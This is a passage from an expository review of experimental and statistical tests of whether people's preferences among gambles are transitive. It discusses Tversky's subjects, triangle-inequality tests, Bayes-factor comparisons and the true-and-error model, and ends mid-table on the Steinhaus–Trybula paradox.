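Five options make ten pairs and 120 possible rankings, so the solid has ten dimensions and 120 corners. Describing the solid by its faces is more useful for a test than describing it by its corners. Mathematicians have proved that, for up to five options, every face comes either from a triangle inequality or from the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. So if a person's choice probabilities satisfy all 20 triangle inequalities, some mixture of rankings produces them exactly.

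With six options, choice probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not come from any mixture of rankings. Call the options A, B, C, A′, B′ and C′. Suppose a person always chooses A over B′ and C′, B over A′ and C′, and C over A′ and B′, and splits evenly on every other pair. These probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality. If they came from a mixture of rankings, each ranking would have to agree with the choices the person always makes. A ranking with A′ above A would then have B and C above A′, and B′ and C′ below A, so it would also have B above B′ and C above C′. By the same reasoning, no ranking can contain more than one of the three upsets "A′ over A", "B′ over B" and "C′ over C". Their probabilities could therefore add up to at most 1 in a mixture, but here they add up to 1.5. According to the companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative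 forced choice data*, it takes 910 inequalities to fully describe the probabilities that mixtures of rankings can produce for six options. Tversky used five gambles, so the triangle inequalities are enough to test his data.

The polytope is also restrictive. With three options, TI permits two thirds of the possible combinations of choice probabilities, and WST permits three quarters. With five options, TI permits 5% and WST about 12%.

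### Subject 1's six violations

Subject 1 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%. For these three gambles the left side of TI is

P(a,c) + P(c,e) − P(a,e) = .70 + .60 − .15 = 1.15,

which exceeds the limit of 1. Five other triples also break it, by .05 to .15. Yet the joint test gives p = .34, meaning that a student whose choices followed a mixture of rankings could quite easily have produced data this far outside the polytope.

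The excess of .15 is small. Each proportion is based on 20 answers, so the inequality would have held if one answer on each of the three pairs had gone the other way. The standard error of the sum is about .17, which is larger than the excess.

The six violations are also not separate pieces of evidence. The student's high rate of choosing d over e contributes to three of them, and the low rate of choosing a over e contributes to two. Small changes to these and a few other probabilities remove all six violations, as the table shows.

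| Choice | Observed | A nearby set that satisfies every TI |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | .75 | .75 |
| a over c | .70 | .64 |
| a over d | .45 | .41 |
| a over e | .15 | .21 |
| b over c | .85 | .85 |
| b over d | .65 | .63 |
| b over e | .40 | .43 |
| c over d | .80 | .77 |
| c over e | .60 | .57 |
| d over e | .85 | .79 |

No probability in the last column differs from the observed one by more than .06, or about one choice in 20.

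The formal test measures this distance with a likelihood-ratio statistic, G², calculated in the same way as Tversky's Q. For Subject 1 the best-fitting point in the polytope gives G² = 1.52. Regenwetter and colleagues compare it with a chi-bar-square distribution whose weights reflect the shape of the polytope around that point:

.08 + .41χ²₁ + .44χ²₂ + .07χ²₃ + .01χ²₄.

The first weight, 8%, is the chance that a student with exactly the best-fitting probabilities would produce a sample inside the polytope, where G² is zero. The remaining terms are chi-square distributions with one to four degrees of freedom, whose chances of exceeding 1.52 are about .22, .47, .68 and .82. Weighting these chances and adding them gives .35, or .34 with unrounded weights.

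### Why counting cycles misleads

Subject 5 violated only one triangle inequality, but this student's data fit the mixture model less well (p = .20) than Subject 1's. Regenwetter and colleagues compare the situation to tossing ten coins 20 times each. The coins can all look fair even if none lands heads exactly ten times, as long as each comes close, but one coin that lands heads every time is enough to reject the claim that all ten are fair, even if the other nine come close.

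Many earlier studies had counted cyclic triples and treated the total as a degree of intransitivity. The count can mislead even when preferences are perfectly reliable. Suppose a person choosing among 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, always prefers the higher number, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cyclic triple, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100, because each option in between forms a cycle with those two. In both cases, reversing that one preference would restore a ranking.

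Counts of cyclic triples also rise when people have weak preferences. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice will produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average, yet their choice probabilities lie in the middle of the polytope. In Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment, the two data sets that significantly violated the mixture model contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200. Twelve other data sets contained more than 29 but didn't significantly violate the model, and six of those fit it perfectly.

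### What the reanalyses found

The results for Tversky's eight students were as follows.

| Student | Triangle inequalities violated | G² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.52 | .34 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.08 | .59 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.36 | .01 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.91 | .25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.71 | .20 |
| 6 | 5 | 7.54 | .05 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

Only Subject 3 violated the mixture model significantly. This student chose d over e all 20 times, so any mixture that fits would need d above e in practically every ranking. Any such ranking that puts a above d must also put a above e. The student chose a over d 12 times, so they should have chosen a over e at least about 12 times, but they did so only five times. The three majority choices also form a cycle, so both WST and TI fail in this sample. Subject 6 shows much the same pattern but falls just short of significance, with a p-value of about .053 based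 on the weights that Regenwetter and colleagues report for this student.

They also applied the test to 107 data sets that pooled the answers of many participants. Twelve lay outside the polytope, four of them significantly. The researchers consider four well within the number of false alarms to expect from 107 tests at the 5% level, but this comparison is too generous to the mixture model. The false-alarm rate is 5% only if the true probabilities lie on the boundary of the polytope, and it is lower if they lie inside. When they lie on the boundary, at least half of all samples should land outside the polytope, so no more than about one in ten of those should be significant. For 12 samples, that means about one. Four is more than expected, although the 107 data sets come from only 18 papers and may not be independent.

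Pooled data are weak evidence about individuals. Suppose some participants prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while the rest are spread evenly over the six possible rankings. The probabilities of those three choices add up to 3 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so the pooled total exceeds the limit of 2 only if more than a third of participants share the cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues also give these results little weight because some of the studies let participants go back and change earlier answers.

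Few studies had tested individuals with many repetitions and no preselection. Tsai and Böckenholt (2006) collected very large numbers of choices from five people, none of whom violated TI significantly. Ranyard and colleagues point out that this study used only four of Tversky's gambles and that participants' choices had no real consequences. By contrast, Waite (2001) found significant violations in four of 12 gray jays.

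Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set, Cash I, used Tversky's probabilities, with his payoffs converted to 2007 dollars ($22.40 to $28.00). The gambles in the second set, Cash II, all had an expected value of $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder. The third set offered gift certificates for sandwiches, film rentals, coffee, paperbacks or music CDs. Each student first ranked these prizes, and the more attractive ones came with lower chances of winning.

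Each student made 818 choices, including 18 for practice and 200 distractors. The researchers rotated through the three sets and the distractors, so that several other choices always separated two presentations of the same pair. In some distractors one gamble was plainly better, which gave students a reason to pay attention. At the end, each student received $10 and played out one of their chosen gambles.

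Four of the 18 students had choice proportions outside the polytope in Cash I, eight in Cash II, and six with the gift certificates. The only significant violations of the model were Respondent 16's, in both cash sets.

The two significant results in the 54 tests both came from Respondent 16, and both had p-values below .01. Two is no more than chance would produce in 54 tests, but if the sets are independent, the probability that any of 18 people would have two p-values below .01 by chance is about one in 200. Respondent 16's violations are therefore probably real, though they could reflect ties, or errors that are unusually common on some pairs, instead of a cycle.

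The companion paper tested WST on the same data and found significant violations in three of the 54 cases, none of them Respondent 16's. In 34 cases, the observed proportions satisfied both WST and TI with no allowance for chance, so the students' majority choices followed a ranking. These cases are the experiment's best evidence for stable rankings.

Other researchers have since used the test to distinguish unstable preferences from cyclic ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who were given five items and chose between each pair 15 times.

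### What the test can miss

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that the mixture model can account for nearly all the data available to them. This is a weaker claim than saying people's preferences are transitive, because the same data can fit two opposing models. Ranyard and colleagues note that this happened with Tversky's students, six of whom had choice proportions that violated WST. For five of the six, WST was an acceptable fit by Iverson and Falmagne's test, but a version of the additive difference model that violates WST also fit well.

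Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to reject WST is no evidence that it holds. Toyoda's test therefore starts from the assumption that WST fails, and only data that clearly contradict this assumption count as evidence for WST.

By this standard, Tversky's experiment was too small to show that anyone was transitive. With 20 choices per pair, Toyoda's cut-off requires a person to choose the best option over the worst at least 15 times in every triple. Subject 8's choices satisfied WST exactly, but they included only 14 choices of a over c, the best and worst options in the triple a, b and c. The cut-off is only approximate in such a small sample, and Toyoda's simulations used at least 100 choices per pair.

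A test that rarely rejects a model is informative only if it would have rejected a false one. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated their test's power, the probability that it rejects a false model, by drawing 1,000 points at random from outside the polytope and simulating 20 choices per pair from each. The test rejected the mixture model in 76.6% of cases.

This figure is an average over simulated people, most of whom are extreme cases. A point drawn at random from outside the polytope violates TI in three or four of the ten triples, by .25 on average, compared with an average of .09 for Subject 1's violations. Anyone with a mild tendency towards cycles would be much closer to the polytope's boundary than most of the simulated people.

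Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with the same probability each time. The three probabilities add up to more than 2, the limit set by TI, only if each is above two thirds. At .65, the person violates WST but satisfies TI, so a test of TI would reject it only by chance, however many times the choices were repeated. At .70, a test of this one inequality with 20 choices per pair would detect the violation only about 15% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 choices per pair. At .80, 20 choices per pair would detect it more than 70% of the time. The experiments are therefore evidence against strong, regular cycles in most participants, but only weak evidence against mild ones.

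Subject 1's results show how much statistical significance depends on sample size. If the choice proportions stay the same, G² grows in proportion to the number of choices. With 80 choices per pair instead of 20, the same proportions would have given a G² of about 6.1. This exceeds the student's 5% cut-off of about 5.4, so the violation of the mixture model would have been significant. But with more data, the proportions might have moved back inside the polytope.

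The polytope's small size is weaker evidence for the mixture model than it seems. Regenwetter and colleagues stress that none of their 1,000 simulated data sets landed inside the polytope, whereas many of the real ones did. But real participants don't have randomly drawn choice probabilities. Someone who always chooses the higher payoff has choice probabilities at a corner of the polytope, and someone who answers almost at random has them near the centre. Both would usually pass the test, as would many people with a weak tendency towards cycles.

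The method also assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another and that their mixture of rankings stays the same throughout the experiment. These assumptions reduce the number of free parameters needed to describe a person from 1,023, one fewer than the number of possible answer patterns, to the ten choice probabilities. Without this reduction, 20 repetitions would be far too few. Birnbaum objects that the reduction also discards the evidence that could distinguish cycles from changing rankings.

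The test is strict in that it makes no allowance for error. Regenwetter and colleagues note that a model that allowed for both changing rankings and errors would leave even fewer significant violations.

### Letting participants report indifference

Regenwetter and colleagues considered forced choice a defect of their own experiment. In a follow-up, *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences* (Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2012), participants could choose either gamble or say they were indifferent. Each participant answered every question 45 times in each of three sets of gambles, according to R Documentation's description of the data, *regenwetter2012*.

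Regenwetter and Davis-Stober tested a model that allows ties, so with five gambles a person can move among 541 rankings instead of 120. They found that participants' choices were consistent with the model and concluded that researchers would do better to develop simple models of changing rankings than new intransitive models.

This result answers one objection to the earlier experiment, since participants could answer "indifferent" instead of inventing a preference. The test is also more sensitive, with 45 repetitions instead of 20. The model requires indifference to be transitive as well, so a person who always said they were indifferent between neighbouring gambles but always preferred e to a would violate it. But participants still could not say that they were unable to compare two gambles. Someone with incomplete preferences had to answer "indifferent" or pick one, and the data would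 not show which answers came from a real tie.

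## Model comparisons that find an intransitive minority

When a person's choices fit both a transitive model and a model with cycles, failing to reject the transitive model is only weak evidence that the person's preferences are transitive. Several researchers have therefore compared how well the two models predict each person's choices, mostly using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data, with each probability averaged over that model's possible parameter values.

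### What a Bayes factor adds

Suppose someone chooses between two gambles 20 times. In one model, the person has a 0.5 probability of choosing the first gamble each time. In a looser model, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely before we see the choices.

If the person chooses the first gamble 15 times, a significance test rejects the coin at the 5% level. But the coin produces exactly 15 of these choices 1.5% of the time, and the looser model, which makes all 21 possible counts equally likely, does so 4.8% of the time, so the Bayes factor is only 3.2 in favour of the looser model. If the person chooses the first gamble 10 times, the Bayes factor is 3.7 in favour of the coin. A significance test could only fail to reject the coin in this case. The Bayes factor is positive evidence for the coin because the looser model gave probability to many results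 that did not occur. Researchers in this field treat a factor above about 3 as strong evidence.

With five gambles, the usual benchmark is an unconstrained model in which each of the ten choice probabilities can take any value. To get the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity (WST) or the triangle inequality (TI), researchers first weight every combination of probabilities by how well it predicts the person's choices. They then divide the share of the total weight that satisfies the condition by the share of all combinations that satisfies it (about 12% for WST and 5% for TI). Because the share of the weight can't exceed 100%, the Bayes factor can't exceed about 8.5 for WST or 20 for TI, however transitive the person is.

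The two methods disagree about Tversky's Subject 1. The significance test gave p = .34 for the mixture model, because some mixtures come very close to this student's choices. Ranyard and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.10, so the unconstrained model predicts the choices ten times better. The Bayes factor is low because it averages over all mixtures, and few come that close. The figure depends on treating every combination of probabilities as equally likely beforehand, which is convenient but not realistic.

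### One experiment, three estimates

In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues (2010) ran a version of Tversky's experiment in a brain scanner. Participants chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles, which ranged from a 29% chance of winning $500 to a 41% chance of winning $400, in play money. They had four seconds for each choice. At the end, the experimenters played out one of the chosen gambles and paid 1% of any winnings in real money.

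The experiment also included 240 control choices between gambles that differed only in their prize or only in their chance of winning. All the participants consistently chose the better gamble, even when the chances differed by three percentage points, the gap between neighbouring gambles in the main task. Difficulty seeing such small differences therefore can't explain cycles here, though it might explain some of those in Tversky's experiment.

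One participant's choices are much harder to reconcile with transitivity than Subject 1's. If the gambles are labelled a to e, from the highest prize to the best chance, this person chose a over b every time and b over c 80% of the time, but a over c only 5% of the time. The probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a add up to 2.75, which exceeds the limit of 2 by more than seven standard errors. The choices also violate WST, so changing rankings and errors that are equally likely in both directions can't explain them, even together.

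The share of participants with cycles is much less certain. For each person, Kalenscher and colleagues calculated the smallest change to the data that would remove every cycle, as a fraction of the largest change that could ever be needed. They called a person intransitive if this index exceeded 0.3, because fewer than 5% of 25,000 simulated people with rational but error-prone choices scored that high. They excluded four of their 31 participants for moving their heads in the scanner and classed 17 of the remaining 27 (63%) as intransitive.

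Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, found far fewer intransitive participants. They had data for 30 of the participants and used Bayes factors to compare five models: the mixture model, WST, two versions of the lexicographic semiorder, and the unconstrained model. A transitive model did best for 14 people, a lexicographic semiorder for four and the unconstrained model for three. The results for the other nine were unclear.

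Only seven of the 30 people (23%) best fit a model that allows cycles, although the index had flagged 18 of the 30. One person with an index of 0.42 strongly fit the mixture model, while another with an index of 0.30 produced very strong evidence against both transitive models.

One of the seven also fit the mixture model well. In two of the nine unclear cases, both transitive models did very badly, and it was unclear only which of the looser models did better. In all, eight of the 30, rather than seven, produced strong evidence against both transitive models.

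When Ranyard and colleagues analysed the same 30 people with different models, they classed 16 (53%) as violating WST. Estimates of the intransitive share in this one experiment range from about a quarter to nearly two thirds, depending on how researchers define intransitivity and which models they compare.

### Two studies with time pressure and other conditions

In *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) reanalysed seven earlier experiments with Bayes factors and ran a new one, with and without time pressure. They found that most people were transitive, although different people fit different transitive models, and that people largely stayed the same type across conditions. In the new experiment, 29 people chose 12 times between each pair of Tversky's gambles without time pressure. Ranyard and colleagues later classed 11 of the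 29 (38%) as violating WST, which is compatible with most people being transitive.

In the largest of these experiments, each of the 60 participants made 960 choices, 12 for each of 20 pairs in each of four conditions. *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences* (Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 2015) compared two mixture models on these data. In one, people move among rankings that may include ties, and in the other, among lexicographic semiorders. *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018) cites this study to support the view that there is still little evidence of intransitivity.

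Alós-Ferrer and colleagues calculate that the average participant in this experiment violated WST on 20.6% of the possible cycles, compared with 15.4% in the brain-scanner experiment. These averages don't show what share of people have cyclic preferences, because the same average could come from a few people with many cycles or from many people with a few.

Guo compared 26 models on Tversky's data, two of the sets of gambles used by Regenwetter and colleagues, and a new experiment. Some were lexicographic semiorders, and others were similarity rules, in which a person ignores small differences on either attribute and has no preference when the remaining differences conflict. Both kinds can produce intransitive preferences. Guo's significance tests gave little evidence against transitivity, but many of the models that allow intransitive preferences also fit well. No model was best overall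 by Bayes factor, because the best model varied widely between people and between sets of gambles.

### Two models built for Tversky's gambles

Ranyard and colleagues asked whether people's preferences form cycles and, if so, what rule produces them. They used a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model, in which people weigh the gap in payoff against the gap in probability. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor describe an earlier application of the model to six replications of Tversky's experiment.

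Tversky's gambles are equally spaced, so two gambles that are d steps apart in payoff are also d steps apart in probability. The full model needs one curve for each attribute. The simplified model needs only the difference between the two curves, and assumes that it is a straight line:

s(d) = a₀ + a₁d.

Here s(d) is the strength of the person's preference for the higher payoff. A logistic function turns it into a choice probability:

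P(higher payoff) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(d))).

The person chooses each gamble half the time when s(d) is zero, which happens at d = −a₀/a₁. If that point lies between one and four steps, the person usually follows one attribute for close pairs and the other for distant pairs, which violates WST. Outside that range, the person usually follows the same attribute for every pair, which satisfies WST. Whether the model violates TI depends on the exact probabilities, so Ranyard and colleagues mapped the combinations of a₀ and a₁ that violate it.

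Their threshold model replaces the line with a single jump, so the strength of preference is c₁ below a threshold t and c₂ above it. If c₁ and c₂ have opposite signs, the model is a lexicographic semiorder with added randomness.

The table compares both models with Subject 1's choices, using a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98 for the difference model, and t = 2.5, c₁ = 1.06 and c₂ = −0.69 for the threshold model.

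| Steps apart | Observed share choosing the higher payoff | Difference model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .81 | .82 | .74 |
| 2 | .65 | .64 | .74 |
| 3 | .43 | .40 | .33 |
| 4 | .15 | .20 | .33 |

Compared with the unconstrained model, the Bayes factor is about 1,400 for the difference model and 10 for the threshold model. The difference model does so well because it fits most of the choices closely with two parameters instead of ten.

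Ranyard and colleagues also included a transitive model in which a person chooses the higher payoff with the same probability for every pair, however far apart the gambles are. Someone who sometimes ranks the gambles by payoff and sometimes by probability would choose this way.

The best-fitting model violates WST for six of Tversky's eight students. It is the difference model for five of them and the threshold model for Subject 5. For Subjects 1, 3 and 6, the best model also violates TI, and both general transitive conditions, WST and TI, do much worse than the unconstrained model. For Subjects 2, 4 and 5, the mixture model does at least as well as the unconstrained one, so changing rankings remain a reasonable explanation of their choices.

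### From 116 people to 77

The full analysis covers five data sets. The last two columns show how many people Ranyard and colleagues classed, using Bayes factors, as violating each condition.

| Data set | Participants | Analysed | Choices per pair | Violate WST | Violate TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Montgomery, 1977 | 21 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Replication by Regenwetter's group | 18 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
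| Time-pressure experiment | 29 | 29 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Brain-scanner experiment | 30 | 30 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 116 | 90 | | 41 | 27 |

Dividing by all 116 participants gives 35% for WST and 23% for TI. But Tversky and Montgomery screened out 26 of them before the main experiment, and this calculation treats all 26 as transitive, though nobody knows how they would have chosen. Leaving them out raises the figures to 46% and 30%, which are probably too high because Tversky and Montgomery selected the 13 people they kept for showing signs of cycles.

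The three unscreened samples avoid this problem. In them, 31 of 77 people (40%) violate WST and 20 (26%) violate TI. The WST share falls to 36% without the three violators whose Bayes factors are slightly below 3. Ranyard and colleagues' significance tests give lower figures, 31% for WST and 14% for TI, partly because the tests class more people as fitting neither the difference model nor the threshold model.

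### Why 40% is probably too high

Ranyard and colleagues identified the best model for each person and then checked whether its best-fitting parameters violate WST. This method makes no allowance for people near the borderline. For one participant in the replication by Regenwetter's group, the fitted difference model gives a 52% chance of choosing the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles, and less than 50% for all other pairs. The model therefore violates WST, and the participant counts as one of the 31. But the participant's actual majority choices follow a ranking exactly. If the model had given 49% instead of 52%, the participant would have counted as transitive.

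The size of the Bayes factors can also mislead. This participant's factor is 114 for the difference model, which allows cycles, and 13 for the mixture model, whose factor cannot exceed about 20. That ceiling exists because the mixture model allows every possible combination of the 120 rankings of five options, most of which look nothing like choices between these gambles. The difference model covers only patterns that depend on the distance between gambles, so much of its advantage comes from being more specific rather than from allowing cycles.

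A fairer test compares each general transitive condition with the unconstrained model, which has no such advantage. WST does better than the unconstrained model for eight of the 31 people, though mostly by a small margin. Sorting all 77 people by the Bayes factors in Ranyard and colleagues' tables, with 3 as the cut-off in either direction, gives the following result.

| Sample | Evidence for both WST and TI | Mixed or weak evidence | Evidence against both | Total |
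|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication by Regenwetter's group | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Time-pressure experiment | 14 | 9 | 6 | 29 |
| Brain-scanner experiment | 7 | 14 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 33 | 28 | 16 | 77 |

About one person in five shows strong evidence against both conditions, and about two in five show evidence for both. The 33 transitive people include 18 who almost always chose the gamble with the higher payoff or almost always chose the one with the better chance of winning. These 18 clearly rank the five gambles, but a person who looks at only one attribute might still switch to the other if the gaps were larger.

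Evidence against both conditions is needed because someone with transitive preferences can violate either one. Respondent 16 is the only person in the replication whose best model violates TI, and also produced the only significant violations of the mixture model in Regenwetter and colleagues' own analysis. In the best-fitting threshold model, this person chooses the gamble with the better chance 96% of the time when the gambles are one or two steps apart, but only 80% of the time when they are three or four steps apart. Respondent 16's majority choices contain no cycle, and someone with the fixed ranking e, d, c, b, a would choose this way if they made more errors on distant pairs than on close ones.

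Some of the 16 people might still have transitive preferences, because a model that allowed for both errors and changing rankings might fit some people who fit neither condition.

### Predicting other choices

The Bayes factors also support the earlier finding that a person's choices in a pretest or another condition help predict whether they will violate WST. By this measure, 20 of the 29 people whom Ranyard and colleagues expected to violate WST did so (69%), compared with 5 of the 31 whom they did not expect to (16%).

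Most of this success comes from experiments that used the same gambles both times. In the time-pressure experiment, 8 of the 10 people predicted to violate WST from their choices under pressure also did so without pressure, compared with 3 of the other 19. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance. In the replication by Regenwetter's group, the predictions came from a second set of gambles with equal expected values. Two of the 6 people predicted to violate WST did so, compared with 2 of the other 12. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people whose preferences form a cycle in one set of gambles may not have a cycle in a similar set.

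### How far the estimates apply

The replication also has the lowest share of people with evidence against both conditions, at 1 of 18, compared with 15 of 59 in the other two unscreened samples combined. Chance could explain the difference. If the true rate were the same in all three samples, 18 people drawn at random from these 77 would include at most one of the 16 with such evidence about 6% of the time. The difference could also be real, because the experiments differed in other ways, including the four-second limit in the scanner.

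Researchers designed all these gambles to produce cycles, so the estimates do not measure how often people's preferences among ordinary options are cyclic. Ranyard and colleagues' simplified model depends on the equal spacing of Tversky's gambles, and they do not claim that it would work for other tasks. They suggest testing other versions of the additive difference model on those.

They are more confident that people weigh differences than that people ignore small ones, but this conclusion depends partly on their statistical assumptions. In the main analysis, counting both transitive and intransitive cases, the difference model did best for 44 of the 90 people and the threshold model for 11. When they instead assumed that all choice probabilities in the threshold model were equally likely beforehand, the figures became 34 and 23.

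Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object to model comparisons in general, which they call a "horse race". If a model with cycles fits better than every transitive model tested, a defender of transitivity can always propose another transitive model. This objection is weaker for the most extreme cases. The brain-scanner participant chose a over b, b over c and c over a, each at least 80% of the time, and no model that combines changing rankings with errors equally likely in both directions would fit those choices.

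Better estimates would require many more people to each answer the same questions many times, which is expensive. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, notes that researchers can rarely obtain such data and develops a test for choices pooled across people instead. In two existing experiments, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images, differences between people were enough to explain why the pooled choices violated a stricter form of stochastic transitivity. Pooled choices can't show whether any individual has a cycle, so the estimate of one in five still comes from 77 people and essentially one kind of gamble.

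## Repeated choices and the separation of error from true preference

The tests and model comparisons so far rely on choice proportions. Birnbaum objects that proportions cannot distinguish Jim's adviser, who always has a ranking, from a person whose preferences form a cycle two thirds of the time and the reverse cycle the rest of the time. Both make each choice in the first cycle two thirds of the time, however often the experimenter asks.

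### Patterns of answers

An experimenter can often tell these two people apart by asking all three questions in one short session and recording the answers as a pattern. The table shows how often each person would give each kind of pattern if neither made errors.

| Answers in one session | Jim's adviser, one ranking per session | Person with the two cycles, one cycle per session | Either person, switching at random before every question |
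|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0% | 67% | 29.6% |
| The reverse cycle | 0% | 33% | 3.7% |
| Any of the six rankings | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

The last column is the same for both people because each answer there is a separate two-in-three chance. Patterns of answers are therefore informative only if a person's preferences usually last longer than one question. Birnbaum thinks they do, while Regenwetter's group analysed their data as if people drew a new ranking for every question.

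### Estimating error from a repeated question

Even if preferences are stable, a cycle in one session could come from an error. To find out how often people make errors, Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked each question twice in the same session, with other questions in between. Their true-and-error model assumes that true preferences don't change during a session, so anyone who changes their answer must have made an error one of the two times.

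Let p be the share of people who truly prefer A to B, and let e be the chance of an error on this question. The model takes e to be below one half, the same for everyone, and independent from one answer to the next. The four possible pairs of answers then have these probabilities:

- A both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- A, then B: p(1 − e)e + (1 − p)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e)
- B, then A: pe(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − e)e = e(1 − e)
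- B both times: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

The chance of changing answers is therefore 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, whatever the value of p. If 32% of people change, the error rate is .20, because 2 × .20 × .80 = .32. The share who chose A twice then gives p, the share who truly prefer A. If 34% chose A twice, half of the people truly prefer A. If only 4% did, nobody truly prefers A, because people who prefer B would choose A twice by error 4% of the time.

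Of the 327 people in a sample Birnbaum tabulated in 2011, 71 changed their answer on one pair of neighbouring gambles, 40 in one direction and 31 in the other. This gives an error rate of about 12%. The model predicts equal numbers of changes in the two directions, and a split of 40 to 31 could easily arise by chance. The same equations apply to one person who answers in many sessions, where p is the share of sessions in which that person truly prefers A.

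### How often errors produce cycles

Suppose a person always ranks A above B and B above C, but has a 20% chance of error on each pair. They will choose A over B, B over C and C over A when they err only on the last choice, which happens .80 × .80 × .20 = 12.8% of the time. The reverse cycle requires errors on the first two choices but not the last, which happens .20 × .20 × .80 = 3.2% of the time.

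Several experimenters, especially those testing regret theory, had treated an imbalance between the two opposite cycles of choices as evidence of intransitive preferences. But ordinary errors can produce this imbalance even when a person has one fixed ranking, and uneven error rates can make it larger. According to Birnbaum, if the error rates are 10% and 30% for the two pairs of options adjacent in the ranking and 40% for the pair made up of the first and last options, one cycle appears about 25 times for every 2 appearances of the other.

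Asking each question twice separates error from true preference better than asking once. The person with a 12.8% chance of giving a cycle once through error has only a 1.6% chance of giving it twice in the same session. A person who truly has the cycle, with the same 20% error rate, gives it twice 26% of the time, because they must answer six questions without an error (.80⁶ = .26).

The full model for three options has eight true patterns (six rankings and two cycles) and a separate error rate for each pair. The probability of any observed set of answers is a sum over the true patterns. Each term is the share of people or sessions with that pattern, multiplied by the probability of making exactly the errors that lead from it to the observed answers. With two answers for each of the three pairs, there are 64 possible combinations of answers, which the model fits with ten free parameters.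 To test transitivity, researchers set the shares of the two cycles to zero and check whether the fit becomes significantly worse.

Birnbaum illustrates the method with invented data from one person over 200 sessions. The person chooses A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 59.5%, so the proportions satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and the triangle inequality (TI). Yet the most common pattern, in 71 sessions, is the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. The true-and-error model fits these data almost perfectly if the person's true preferences follow the cycle in 66% of sessions and the ranking A, C, B in the rest. No mixture of rankings fits the data, even when the model allows for errors.

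### Tversky's gambles again

Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied the model to their large samples, using Tversky's gambles a, c and e.

| Participants | Display of probabilities | Gave the same cycle twice | Estimated share with a true cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 students | Numbers | 10 | 5% |
| 327 students, prizes 100 times larger | Numbers | 2 | 1% |
| 321 students | Discs, with numbers for half | 8 | 4% |
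| 340 people online | Discs, with numbers for some | 8 | 5.8% with discs only, 1.1% with numbers |

Some of these cycles are probably real, because a model without cycles fit significantly worse than one with them among everyone who saw only discs. However, the cycles may reflect difficulty telling similar discs apart. The model did not fit the first two samples well, partly because some people make many more errors than others. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez allowed for this in the first sample, the estimate fell from 5% to 3%.

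These rates cover only one of the ten possible triples, a, c and e. Someone who ignores differences of one step in probability but not two has cycles among Tversky's five gambles, but none in this triple. People's answers across all ten pairs suggest that the model missed few such people. In the first two samples, 230 people gave the same answer both times on every pair. Of these, 209 always chose the higher probability or always chose the higher payoff, so at most 9% of this consistent group could have had a cycle anywhere.

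Birnbaum reports that his 2012 study with Bahra, of 136 people, also found very few with systematic cycles. Examining a person's whole pattern of choices can reveal possible cycles that earlier tests missed. In the 2011 replication by Regenwetter's group, Participant 4 usually chose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning when the gambles were three steps apart. This person gave the same complete cycle of four gambles on 12 of 20 passes. Birnbaum calculates that independent choices from changing rankings would produce this cycle on at most 32% of passes, and that the probability of 12 or more in 20 is .008. With 18 participants and five sets of four gambles, however, one such result could easily be chance.

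Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, looked for cycles from a different source. They started from a gamble that pays $96 with a 90% chance and otherwise $12, and used it to build one slightly better gamble and one slightly worse:

- Better: 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12
- Worse: 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12

In earlier experiments, about 70% of undergraduates chose the worse of two such gambles over the better one. If people notice which gamble is better in the two simpler comparisons with the original, but not in the harder comparison between the two gambles, their preferences will form a cycle. In three studies, the first two with 28 and 54 participants, many people again chose the worse gamble, but very few, if any, had a true cycle. People also chose the worse gamble less often as the experiment went on, so their preferences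 were not stable.

### The Steinhaus–Trybula paradox

By this point the true-and-error evidence suggested that cycles were rare, at least with the gambles that researchers had tried. A mathematical puzzle that Steinhaus and Trybula published in 1959 led to a set of gambles that produced many more. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes | Beats the next lottery when |
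|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 2 or 4 meets B's 1, or 9 meets any of B's prizes |
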